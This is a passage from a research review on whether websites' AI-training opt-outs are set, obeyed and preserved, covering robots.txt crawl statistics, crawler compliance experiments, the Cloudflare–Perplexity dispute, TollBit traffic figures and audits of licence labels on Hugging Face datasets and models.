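The opt-out is already law in the EU, so respondents there faced a different question. According to a 2025 summary by the Council of the EU, most stakeholders called for workable opt-outs. Many collecting societies, which manage rights for groups of creators, criticised the lack of standards, and some respondents didn't know who was entitled to opt a work out.

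On 18 March 2026 the British government published its report and said it no longer had a preferred option. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that the government has ruled out a broad exception without an opt-out, while Osborne Clarke writes that all options remain open. Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* lists creators' control and transparency among the areas for further work. For now, as Simmons & Simmons explain, anyone who copies protected works in the UK for commercial AI training needs a licence. A British photographer therefore doesn't have to opt out of such copying, though a shared standard could help her offer a licence.

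## Measurements of who publishes usage rules and who sets them

Anyone can download a website's robots.txt, so researchers can count the sites that refuse AI training. Finding out who decided to refuse is harder, because the file doesn't identify its author and the platform that hosts a site often writes it. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled the websites of five countries to count the refusals and find out who decided on them.

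### A crawl of five countries

Lawenda started from the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, and 3,445,751 of them responded. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or contained the Content Signals value `ai-train=no`. Rarer forms, such as TDMRep and refusals in ordinary language, also counted. A rule against all crawlers did not count, because it isn't specific to AI.

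By this definition, 45,837 sites (about 1.3 per cent) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda compared each file with the templates of known vendors to find out who had written the refusals. Some vendors include a refusal unless the customer turns it off (a vendor default), while others include one only if the customer turns it on. Identical files that matched no template probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files, though blind labelling suggested that software had generated 43 per cent of those too.

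Vendor defaults accounted for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones, against 15 to 20 per cent in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from the shop platform Shoptet. Without its template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 per cent. Shoptet seems to have added the opt-out in a single release, because 23 of 25 sampled shops acquired it between their archived copies of August and September 2026. A crawl in July would probably have found few Czech opt-outs.

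| Vendor | Refusal of AI training | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | on unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | on unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | off unless the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | off unless the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

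The vendors have different customers, so this isn't an experiment, but differences between customers are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

National law seems to matter less than the choice of platform. The five countries worded the EU opt-out differently, and Slovakia requires no particular form. Yet once Lawenda's statistical model controls for each site's platform, the Czech lead over Germany shrinks from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and the Slovak lead from 2.36 to 0.38. The model probably overstates the platforms' effect somewhat, because a shop that has replaced its platform's robots.txt counts as having no platform.

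### Whose choice a default expresses

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent". The EU opt-out belongs to the rightsholder, who may be neither the platform nor its user. If the chair shop used Shoptet, the platform would have refused training on the shop's behalf, and the shop's file would cover a picture that belongs to the photographer.

The refusal is arguably still the shop's own, because Shoptet documents the setting, and a trial shop that Lawenda opened in November 2026 displayed the preselected values on its administration page. Some owners do change the setting, since about 1 per cent of Shoptet shops permit all uses. More than 30 per cent have no line, but the files don't show whether their owners removed it or never received it.

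However, an unchanged default is weak evidence that anyone made a choice, whether or not the site refuses AI training. Squarespace's 0.19 per cent refusal rate does not mean that the other owners welcome AI training, because many may never have seen the switch. Lawenda suggests interviewing or surveying site owners to find out.

A platform could also ask each customer at sign-up whether to block AI crawlers, as Cloudflare has done since July 2025. This should produce fewer refusals than blocking by default, but the refusals would be much better evidence of the owner's intent. Whether a default setting counts as the rightsholder's decision under EU law remains open.

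Even a file that an organisation wrote for itself can misrepresent its policy. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to an IETF mailing list, the writer recalls that the Library of Congress's site blocked crawlers from public-domain material. The block was not the library's policy, but a deputy librarian could not get it removed.

### Opt-outs missing from Common Crawl's lists

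Lawenda's domain lists came from Common Crawl. Sites that block its crawler, CCBot, are mostly missing from the archive, so the lists leave out many of the sites that a study of opt-outs should count.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes all 493,505 registered names, which allowed Lawenda to measure the error. Of 10,000 domains drawn at random, 7,787 responded.

| Slovak registry sample | On Common Crawl's list | Not on the list |
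|---|---|---|
| Sites that responded | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| Opt-outs that block CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Other opt-outs | 2.59% | 2.03% |
| All opt-outs | 2.94% | 4.78% |

The difference comes from sites that block CCBot. In the whole sample, 4.30 per cent of sites opted out, so the list missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

The list also overstates the share of opt-outs that come from vendor defaults, which was 71 per cent on the Slovak list but 30 per cent in the registry sample. Shoptet's line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, but Cloudflare's managed file does, and 46 of the 47 sites that used it were missing from the list. The Czech figure of 78 per cent is therefore probably also too high, but nobody can say by how much because the Czech registry doesn't publish its domains.

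### Popular sites and news sites

In Lawenda's data, sites on Tranco, a public ranking of popular websites, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. Most other studies sample popular sites or news publishers, so their opt-out rates are much higher.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study, covers the period when refusals first spread. It examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public text corpora built from Common Crawl. It used archived copies of robots.txt to measure how much of the text came from sites that fully blocked at least one of several AI developers or web archives. Between April 2023 and April 2024, this share rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent overall, and from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent among the largest sources. The shares are weighted by amount of text, so one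 large newspaper can count for more than thousands of small shops.

The rise followed OpenAI's announcement of GPTBot in August 2023. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* found that the number of sites with a rule for GPTBot went from zero to almost 125,000 that month and to 578,000 by November. Among sites that blocked any of the organisations that Longpre and colleagues tracked, 91.5 per cent blocked OpenAI but only 52.2 per cent blocked Meta. About 4.5 per cent of sites blocked a crawler name that Anthropic doesn't recognise but left out ClaudeBot, its real one. Site owners who rely on lists of names evidently struggle to keep them complete, which supports the case for a single token.

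Later studies differ mainly in which sites they sampled. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million sites most visited in Google's Chrome browser. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares 3,369 news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with 710 that it associates with misinformation. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 popular landing pages in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* tracks about 500 publishers.

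| Study | Sites | What counts as a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | German sites on Common Crawl's list | an opt-out specific to AI | 0.70% |
| Longpre and colleagues | random sites found in all three corpora | full block of at least one tracked organisation | 3.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | top million | full block of GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Zyte | popular landing pages | a rule against a named AI crawler | 12.7% |
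| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | top thousand | full block of GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Longpre and colleagues | 2,000 largest sources in a corpus | full block of at least one tracked organisation | 26.5% |
| Zyte | popular landing pages | a named block or a block on all crawlers | 39.9% |
| IPTC | publishers | block of at least one of 63 crawlers | 49% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | reliable news sites with a robots.txt | full block of at least one of 63 crawlers | 60.0% |

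### Why the rates differ

Measured blocking rates depend most on which sites are sampled. Zyte found that 64 per cent of newspapers but only 3 per cent of furniture sites name an AI crawler in order to block it, so the rate for news sites is a very poor guide to the rate for furniture sites.

Blocking rates also depend on what counts as blocking. Half of IPTC's publishers block at least one of 63 crawlers, but only 38.1 per cent block GPTBot. Some counts include any mention of a crawler in robots.txt, even one that allows it. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare data in which GPTBot is both the most often disallowed and the most often allowed AI crawler. The choice of denominator matters less here. The 60.0 per cent rate for reliable news sites excludes those without a robots.txt file, and including them would lower it to about 58 per cent. Misinformation sites lack the file more often, so their rate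 would drop from 9.1 to 6.7 per cent.

Blocks on all crawlers cause the most confusion. In *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, Andrews gives Zyte's figure of 39.9 per cent, which includes the 27.2 per cent of sites that supposedly block every crawler. He concedes that such a rule may predate the AI debate by a decade. The 27.2 per cent is also doubtful, because Zyte reports elsewhere that only 1.4 per cent of the same pages have a blanket `Disallow: /`. The lower figure fits other evidence better. In the files that Longpre and colleagues collected, only 1.3 per cent of the rule groups for all crawlers closed the whole site. Adding such blocks to Lawenda's count raises the national rates only slightly, to between 1.19 and 4.03 per cent. Zyte's 27.2 per cent may include sites that close only some directories.

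Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also appear to count rules that block all crawlers. They report that GPTBot is fully blocked on 10.6 per cent of sites, but only roughly 7 per cent of the robots.txt files in their sample name it (about 36 per cent name at least one crawler, and about 20 per cent of those name GPTBot).

Even similar counts can give different results. HasData's *AI Crawler Block Index* and StackFox's *Who's Blocking AI?* (2026) both use Tranco's top sites, but HasData reports that 7.9 per cent block GPTBot, while StackFox reports 17 per cent. StackFox's February figure covers only 7,636 sites, so how each study handled sites that didn't respond may explain part of the gap.

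### Adoption of the newer formats

Hardly any site uses a format other than robots.txt. In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, rules for named crawlers and Content Signals, which also sit in robots.txt, account for more than 93 per cent of opt-outs. Content Signals make up 81 per cent in the Czech Republic because of Shoptet, so most Czech opt-outs are in a format that crawlers apparently don't read yet.

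TDMRep is the main form in at most 1.73 per cent of cases. Among IPTC's roughly 500 publishers, nine had a TDMRep file, three had an ai.txt file and two linked to RSL terms. The RSL count is low given its long list of endorsers, although IPTC's sample may include few of them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the informal `noai` tag on less than 0.2 per cent of sites. These numbers suggest that few formats could meet the European Commission's condition of wide adoption, and that a single vendor could change that within weeks.

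Estimates for terms of service differ even more. Lawenda found opt-outs from data mining or AI training in the terms of at most 0.092 per cent of sites. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted about 45 per cent of the text in C4, but they also counted general bans on crawling and weighted each site by how much text it contributed.

### Blocks that leave no trace in a file

A count of robots.txt files does not include blocks that a server or content delivery network enforces. Cloudflare, which runs one such network, reports that more than a million customers have turned on its one-click block for AI crawlers.

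Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot to test whether sites block the crawler. About 25 per cent of reliable news sites and 26 per cent of misinformation sites refused the request. The large gap between the two groups' robots.txt files therefore disappears in this test, although it partly returns under the older name anthropic-ai, which 18 per cent of reliable sites and 10 per cent of misinformation sites refused. Misinformation sites are thus less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest. The test can't show whether the site's owner or its host set up the block.

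None of these counts shows whether real crawlers obey the files, which requires tests on the crawlers themselves.

### What refusals do to open corpora

If crawlers obey usage rules, the sites that most often refuse crawling will gradually disappear from new corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting block GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. They also examined FineWeb, a public corpus of English text filtered from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent.

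The paper doesn't claim that blocking caused these changes, and changes in what people publish or in how Common Crawl selects pages could have contributed. The size of the shift is also uncertain because the paper doesn't reconcile its figures. The second change is a relative increase of 12 per cent, but its discussion gives increases of 54.6 per cent for left-leaning and 43.5 per cent for right-leaning partisan sites, comparing the periods before and after 2023.

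Other measures of quality have not declined. The share of FineWeb that a model rates as educational rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. But more than 20 per cent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from pages that sites now bar Common Crawl from crawling. The old copies remain in the corpus, so a new refusal mainly affects later crawls, and open corpora may lose recent material first.

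Developers with licences can keep collecting articles that researchers who depend on open corpora will no longer receive. For example, The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refuse other AI crawlers.

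## Field tests and traffic logs on whether AI crawlers obey

A web server logs every request it receives, including the time, the file requested, and the visitor's network address and self-reported software name. The owner of the chair shop can search her log for GPTBot to see whether it fetched photographs that her robots.txt disallows, though the log won't show what OpenAI did with them. Logs can therefore show whether a crawler obeyed a `Disallow` line, but not whether its operator followed a preference about training, such as Kelley's policy token, which doesn't restrict fetching.

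### An experiment on a university website

In 2025 a team of university researchers recorded how bots reacted to four versions of the robots.txt file on a busy site at their own institution, using each version for two weeks. The first was a baseline, the second asked bots to wait between requests (a crawl delay), the third put part of the site off limits, and the fourth banned bots from all of it. For each restriction, the team calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1.

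| Rule | Compliance ratio | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl delay | share of requests that came at least the requested time after the previous one | 0.62 |
| Restricted path | share of requests that kept to the permitted part of the site | 0.31 |
| Full ban | share of requests that were for robots.txt itself | 0.26 |

Under a full ban, a bot may still fetch robots.txt. Its score is the share of its requests that were for that file, so a bot that fully complies scores 1.00. The training crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1.00. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, scored 0.20, meaning four in five of its requests were for disallowed pages. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0.03.

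The averages are harder to interpret than the scores of single bots. A bot that visits once a day complies with any crawl delay, even if it has never read the file, so 0.62 probably overstates obedience. The average for the full ban, 0.26, probably understates it, because busy bots count for more. If one bot requests robots.txt 20 times and nothing else, and another makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them for robots.txt, their scores are 1.00 and 0.03. The average is about 0.52 if each bot counts equally, but about 0.05 (50 out of 1,020) if each request does. A bot that stays away doesn't count at all, although it may be the most obedient. The 0.26 therefore describes the traffic that a banned site still receives, not the proportion of bots that obey.

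False identities can distort the scores in either direction. Anyone can send requests under the name Bytespider and make ByteDance look worse. Chen, Canini and colleagues discuss the experiment in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) and point out that studies based on declared names miss bots that present themselves as ordinary browsers.

The four versions also ran one after another on a single site, so some changes may reflect the crawlers' schedules. *State of the Bots* (2025), a report by TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers, describes training crawlers as working in intense bursts followed by quiet periods. A crawler in a quiet period during the full ban could have appeared to obey it only because it was making few requests.

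### Test sites and a survey of artists

A second experiment supports the results for the large training crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 AI-related names that site owners can use in robots.txt and reports which crawlers respected the file on test sites. Three of the names, including Google-Extended, don't belong to separate crawlers. The experiment produced results for only eight of the other 21.

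Seven of the eight crawlers that the researchers could judge obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OpenAI's fetcher ChatGPT-User. Bytespider did not, and the researchers couldn't judge PerplexityBot. They also found that most of the crawlers behind AI assistants, a group that includes many smaller apps, ignored robots.txt.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Almost all of them wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. Most of that group understood it after reading a short explanation, and three-quarters of those who understood it said they were likely to use it. Yet 77 per cent of the artists new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. The field tests suggest that these doubts are justified for many assistants but not for the best-known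 training crawlers.

Of 38 artists who had their own websites and knew about robots.txt, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over its contents. Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that most used one of eight hosting providers. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let artists edit the file freely. Squarespace offered a switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17 per cent of the artists there had turned it on, compared with 0.19 per cent of Squarespace sites in Lawenda's crawl.

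The survey can't represent artists in general, because the team recruited participants through professional networks and asked them to pass the survey on. About 59 per cent of participants used Glaze, a tool that alters pictures to make them less useful for AI training. Shawn Shan, a co-author of the paper, helped develop Glaze. Artists who worry less about AI may know even less about robots.txt than the participants did.

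### Fetchers that answer users' questions

To study the fetchers of AI assistants, Chen and colleagues ran two websites between September and November 2026. The pages contained random codes, which the researchers asked AI services to quote. A correct answer proved that the service had read the page. They also gave each service a page address with a different tag, so they could tell from the log which service was responsible for a request, whatever name the fetcher gave.

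| Company | Name the fetcher gives | Page requests per question (median) | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | none seen |
| xAI | an ordinary browser | 6 | none traceable to xAI |

The paper's test shows which fetchers request robots.txt. It doesn't show whether they obey restrictions in the file, because both websites allowed every crawler to fetch everything. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt".

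A fetcher that never requests robots.txt could still follow it if the company already held a copy. When TollBit tested ChatGPT in 2025, it saw another OpenAI crawler, OAI-SearchBot, request robots.txt at times unrelated to the test questions. The evidence on xAI is weaker still because the researchers could not tag the address of robots.txt, so a request for it from xAI would have looked like one from any other browser. Claude-User reads the file, but the test doesn't show that it would obey a ban.

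OpenAI's documentation makes the paper's conclusion plausible for ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues quote its explanation that a person initiates these visits and that OpenAI does not use the fetcher for automatic crawling, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI removed its promise of compliance for ChatGPT-User on 9 December 2025, after Liu and colleagues had published their finding that the fetcher obeyed. The two findings need not conflict, because they probably reflect different policies.

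Other companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these visits. According to PPC Land, Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, as described in its documentation. Anthropic says all three of its bots, including Claude-User, follow the file.

OpenAI's argument has some merit. The robots.txt standard describes crawlers as automated clients and doesn't mention visits that a user triggers. If a customer opens the page about the dining chair in a browser, nobody expects the browser to check robots.txt first.

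But a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it, while an AI service may also use its copy to answer other people. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a service about one code on a page, then using another account to ask about a different code on the same page. If the second answer was correct and the server had received no new request, the service had reused its copy. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused the page in every completed trial. A stored copy that serves many customers is more like a search engine's index than a browser, so the argument that a user requested the page is weak for everyone after the first user.

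Reuse also weakens a site's control over copies that a service already has. Websites can send a `Cache-Control` header to say how long others may reuse a page. The researchers tried 19 settings, and none changed how OpenAI or xAI reused pages. OpenAI fetched a page again after about 30 minutes regardless of the header, while xAI didn't fetch any page again during the 80-minute test. Anthropic also ignored the header at first, but from 17 October it fetched the researchers' pages again if they carried the strictest setting, `no-store`.

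If the chair shop corrects a price, assistants may therefore keep quoting the old one. In tests with changed pages, OpenAI began to give updated answers after about half an hour, but about 60 per cent of its answers were out of date even after it had fetched the new version. Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. TollBit's earlier tests also found a half-hour limit for ChatGPT, while Claude was still returning its first copy of a page after 16 days.

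When an AI company reuses a fetched page, researchers who study compliance cannot tell from the visits in a log how many answers drew on that copy. A publisher who charges for each fetch is paid once, even if the copy serves a thousand customers. Publishers also could not easily use robots.txt to single out xAI's fetcher, which gives no name of its own and sent its requests from more than a thousand networks.

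Chen and colleagues used two new domains with plain text, but services may treat established sites differently. Their results are also likely to go out of date quickly, since Anthropic changed its treatment of `no-store` during the study.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The dispute over user-triggered visits became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading websites' blocks. Cloudflare had registered new domains, banned all bots in robots.txt and asked Perplexity about the pages, and Perplexity's answers described their contents. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity used an undeclared one that looked like an ordinary browser and made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list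 of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that it fetched pages because its users asked about them, so its software was acting as the users' assistant and not as a crawler. It also disputed the traffic figures, saying Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

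Cloudflare's test is better evidence than Chen and colleagues' that a service answered from pages it had been told not to fetch, because only Cloudflare's test included a ban. In its first reply, Perplexity accepts that this happened and defends it as a response to users, who in this case were Cloudflare's staff. Its second reply is about how much of the disguised traffic was Perplexity's, which outsiders can't settle without both companies' records. Even if some requests did pass through another company's browsers, a site owner had no way to recognise them as Perplexity's and refuse them.

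Cloudflare stood to gain from accusing Perplexity, because it sells bot protection and was already testing Pay Per Crawl. Perplexity also had a stake in the dispute, because its product depends on access to the web. The university researchers, who sold no such products, also found PerplexityBot ignoring a full ban, but their experiment doesn't show whether Perplexity sent the disguised requests.

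### What TollBit's percentages count

TollBit has published figures on traffic to ordinary publishers' sites since late 2024. It also sells publishers a paywall for bots and sells AI companies access to those publishers' content, so it benefits if publishers stop relying on robots.txt. It has called for a law requiring automated visitors to identify themselves.

The figures seem to show that bots ignored robots.txt more and more until the end of 2025, then obeyed it much more often in 2026. The March 2025 count comes from TollBit, and the figures for the end of that year come from *In Graphic Detail*, an article in the media trade publication Digiday. The 2026 figure comes from PPC Land, which took it from a report in Search Engine Journal.

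| Period | Figure | What TollBit counted |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| March 2025 | over 26 million | the same, as a number and not a share |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | page visits ("scrapes") by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| October to December 2025 | 42% | the same, for ChatGPT-User alone |
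| January to June 2026 | about 15% | fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites |

The fall from 30 to 15 per cent doesn't show an improvement, because the first figure is a share of visits and the second a share of fetchers. If TollBit identified 20 fetchers and three of them reached a forbidden page, the result would be 15 per cent however many visits those three made. The 2026 figure also covers only Europe and leaves out training crawlers.

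The rise from 3.3 to 30 per cent doesn't prove that bots became less obedient either. These figures appear to be shares of all AI bot visits, including visits to sites that allow them. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and makes 100 requests to each of ten sites. If one site bans it, 10 per cent of its requests break a rule. If two more sites ban it, the share rises to 30 per cent, although the bot behaves as before. TollBit's customers added bans over this period.

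The mix of bots also changed. Digiday reports that visits by training crawlers to TollBit's customers fell by around 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by fetchers rose by around 33 per cent. If fetchers obey less often than training crawlers, this shift alone would raise the overall share of violations.

To measure obedience, TollBit would need to divide violations by the number of times a rule applied. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* describes TollBit's 30 per cent figure in roughly this way, as the proportion of the time that bots ignored robots.txt. Digiday instead calls it a share of all AI bot visits, which matches the wording of TollBit's earlier reports.

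In the 2026 figures, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, the fetcher of the search company You.com, each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name. This measure is more useful to the chair shop's owner because it covers only sites that had stated a rule. But a site counts after a single forbidden visit, so a bot that visits often will look worse than one that visits rarely, even if both ignore bans equally often.

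Newer fetchers may appear compliant simply because few sites have banned them, and PPC Land notes that a bot can't violate a rule that a site hasn't set. Only 9 per cent of European websites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 per cent in North America.

TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden address as a bypass, even if the operator's documentation doesn't promise compliance. Much of what it records for ChatGPT-User may therefore be behaviour that OpenAI now openly defends. The 42 per cent is still awkward for OpenAI, which promised compliance in its documentation for most of that quarter. Either ChatGPT-User stopped complying before the documentation changed, or it had never fully complied, or other visitors were using its name.

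TollBit also lists OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the companies whose crawlers sometimes bypassed publishers' rules in 2025. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that crawlers from all three obeyed. Both findings could be true, because each company runs several bots and TollBit covers far more sites than an experiment can. TollBit's percentages don't describe the web as a whole, though, because its customers are unusual. In one group, 73 per cent were blocking GPTBot in June 2025.

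### Visitors without a recognisable name

All these percentages depend on recognising AI traffic, which is becoming harder. TollBit describes AI companies using automated browsers, often run by contractors, that appear in a site's log as human visitors. Requests from an AI browser such as Perplexity's Comet seem to come from the customer's own computer. If an AI company moved its visits from a named fetcher to such a browser, its measured compliance would improve even though the site had lost control over those visits.

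The problem also affects small institutions. The Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, surveyed organisations with online cultural collections and found that some bots identified themselves clearly while others hid their source. Few respondents had been tracking bots beforehand, and many noticed the increase in traffic only when it knocked their collections offline. They couldn't rely on robots.txt to prevent this. Fetchers also ignore requests meant to limit server load, which is a separate problem from consent. When Chen and colleagues' server reported a temporary failure and asked for a ten-second pause, no service waited and then tried again.

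Site owners now have better tools for checking bots that identify themselves. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) announced a page that shows customers which crawlers requested forbidden paths, which rule they broke and how often. Owners can use it to decide which bots to block at the server. Liu and colleagues found that such blocking offered stronger protection than robots.txt, although the lists of blocked crawlers were incomplete.

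From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and user-triggered agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that newly join its network, according to PPC Land. Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land also reports a study by researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, who found that news publishers lost roughly 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. The loss also appeared in data from a panel of human web users, so fewer bot visits do not fully explain it.

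## Audits of whether licences and consent signals survive in datasets

To find out whether an owner's terms survive after a crawler copies a page or picture, researchers compare the labels in published datasets and models with the original sources. Server logs don't record what happens after the copy is made. These audits cover only released material, so their results describe open datasets and models, not the private corpora behind most commercial models.

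### The Data Provenance Initiative's licence audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this kind, covers 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning from 44 widely used collections.

For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported in the paper, on GitHub, on Hugging Face and on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to code and data. They then looked for a licence the authors had given the data itself. A licence for the accompanying code didn't count, and a Hugging Face label counted only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. If they found none, they recorded the licence as unspecified. They sorted the rest by whether commercial use was allowed, whether users had to credit the source, and whether derived works had to carry the same licence (a "share-alike" condition). If a dataset had several licences, they used the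 strictest one for each point.

The three sites each listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. The annotators could find none for only 31 per cent, so more than half of the datasets with no licence listed on a given site did have one.

Longpre and colleagues also report that labels were too permissive in 29 per cent of cases on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. These rates count a dataset with no label as too permissive if its real licence forbids commercial use. The 352 datasets with a non-commercial licence show the difference between a missing label and a wrong one.

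| Label on the site | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| commercial use allowed | 49 | 113 | 2 |
| no licence given | 303 | 152 | 191 |
| non-commercial | 0 | 80 | 157 |
| academic use only | 0 | 7 | 2 |

The 113 datasets in the first row are more dangerous than datasets without a licence. A careful developer would probably avoid an unlicensed dataset, but a search of Hugging Face for commercially usable data would have returned these 113. Contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

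Five large collections supplied 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, so the percentages mostly describe how well those five were documented. The team treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using the output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up 12.3 per cent of the licences, and it is disputed whether they bind people who did not generate the data themselves. Some "wrong" labels may therefore reflect a legal disagreement. The annotators checked what a dataset's creators had declared, but not whether the creators had the right to declare it. If someone had put the photographer's picture of the chair in a dataset and licensed it for commercial use, the annotators would have accepted the licence.

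### Model cards in 2022 and after

To trace a licence from a dataset to a model, an auditor has to know which datasets the model was trained on. Developers usually give this information in a model card, a page that documents the model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had cards in October 2022. The paper gives this share as 44.2 per cent, but the counts work out at 42.8 per cent. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

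About 74 per cent of the model cards had a section on training, and 33 per cent of those sections described the training data. Counting models that had no card, an estimated one model in ten came with a description of its data. The estimate is rough because Liang and colleagues used software to identify sections and topics.

By August 2025 Hugging Face had 1.9 million models, and Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1 per cent named a training dataset in the metadata field meant for it. Because a description in prose differs from an entry in a field, the two figures don't prove a decline, but they don't show an improvement either. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports evaluation metrics in over 90 per cent of 100 model cards, whereas only 15 per cent of the 2022 cards had a section on evaluation. But a sample of 100 cards, scored by a different method, can't show how documentation has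 changed across the site.

### Permissive labels without the licence

Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow almost any use, but they require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. In their February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues call it "permissive-washing" to label something with such a licence but leave out the text and notice.

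The researchers began with the models and datasets they had linked on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for code that contained a model's full name. Because a name can also appear in a comment, they parsed each Python file and kept only projects whose code loads the model. They also dropped projects with no GitHub stars. This left 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, each part had one of the three permissive labels.

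For these, the researchers downloaded files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE and README and ran them through ScanCode, a program that compares files with over 32,000 known licence texts and variants. A dataset, model or application passed if ScanCode found at least 90 per cent of the licence text and at least one copyright notice.

| | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
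| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, seven of 462 datasets and models passed. The most likely reason is that GitHub and Hugging Face are designed differently. GitHub projects usually have a separate licence file, while Hugging Face publishers enter the licence's name in the metadata at the top of the README and may think this is enough.

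The researchers then searched further down the chain for the copyright notices of the few datasets and models that had passed. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28 per cent) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (6 per cent). The first rate is imprecise because so few datasets qualified. Both may be slightly low because the search required the exact wording, apart from capitals and punctuation, and counted reworded credits as lost.

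### A non-commercial restriction lost in two steps

Losing a restriction matters more than losing the notice of a permissive licence, which stays permissive without it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 87,639 chains in which every part had a recognisable licence. Permissive licences were followed by a permissive licence on the application in 95.1 per cent of cases. Each type of licence with stronger conditions, such as non-commercial or share-alike, survived in fewer than 7 per cent.

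One of their examples is wukong100m, a dataset of images and captions whose licence prohibits commercial use and derivatives. It has 89 downstream models, and none of them carries the restriction. Suppose a developer builds an image search for the chair shop with such a model:

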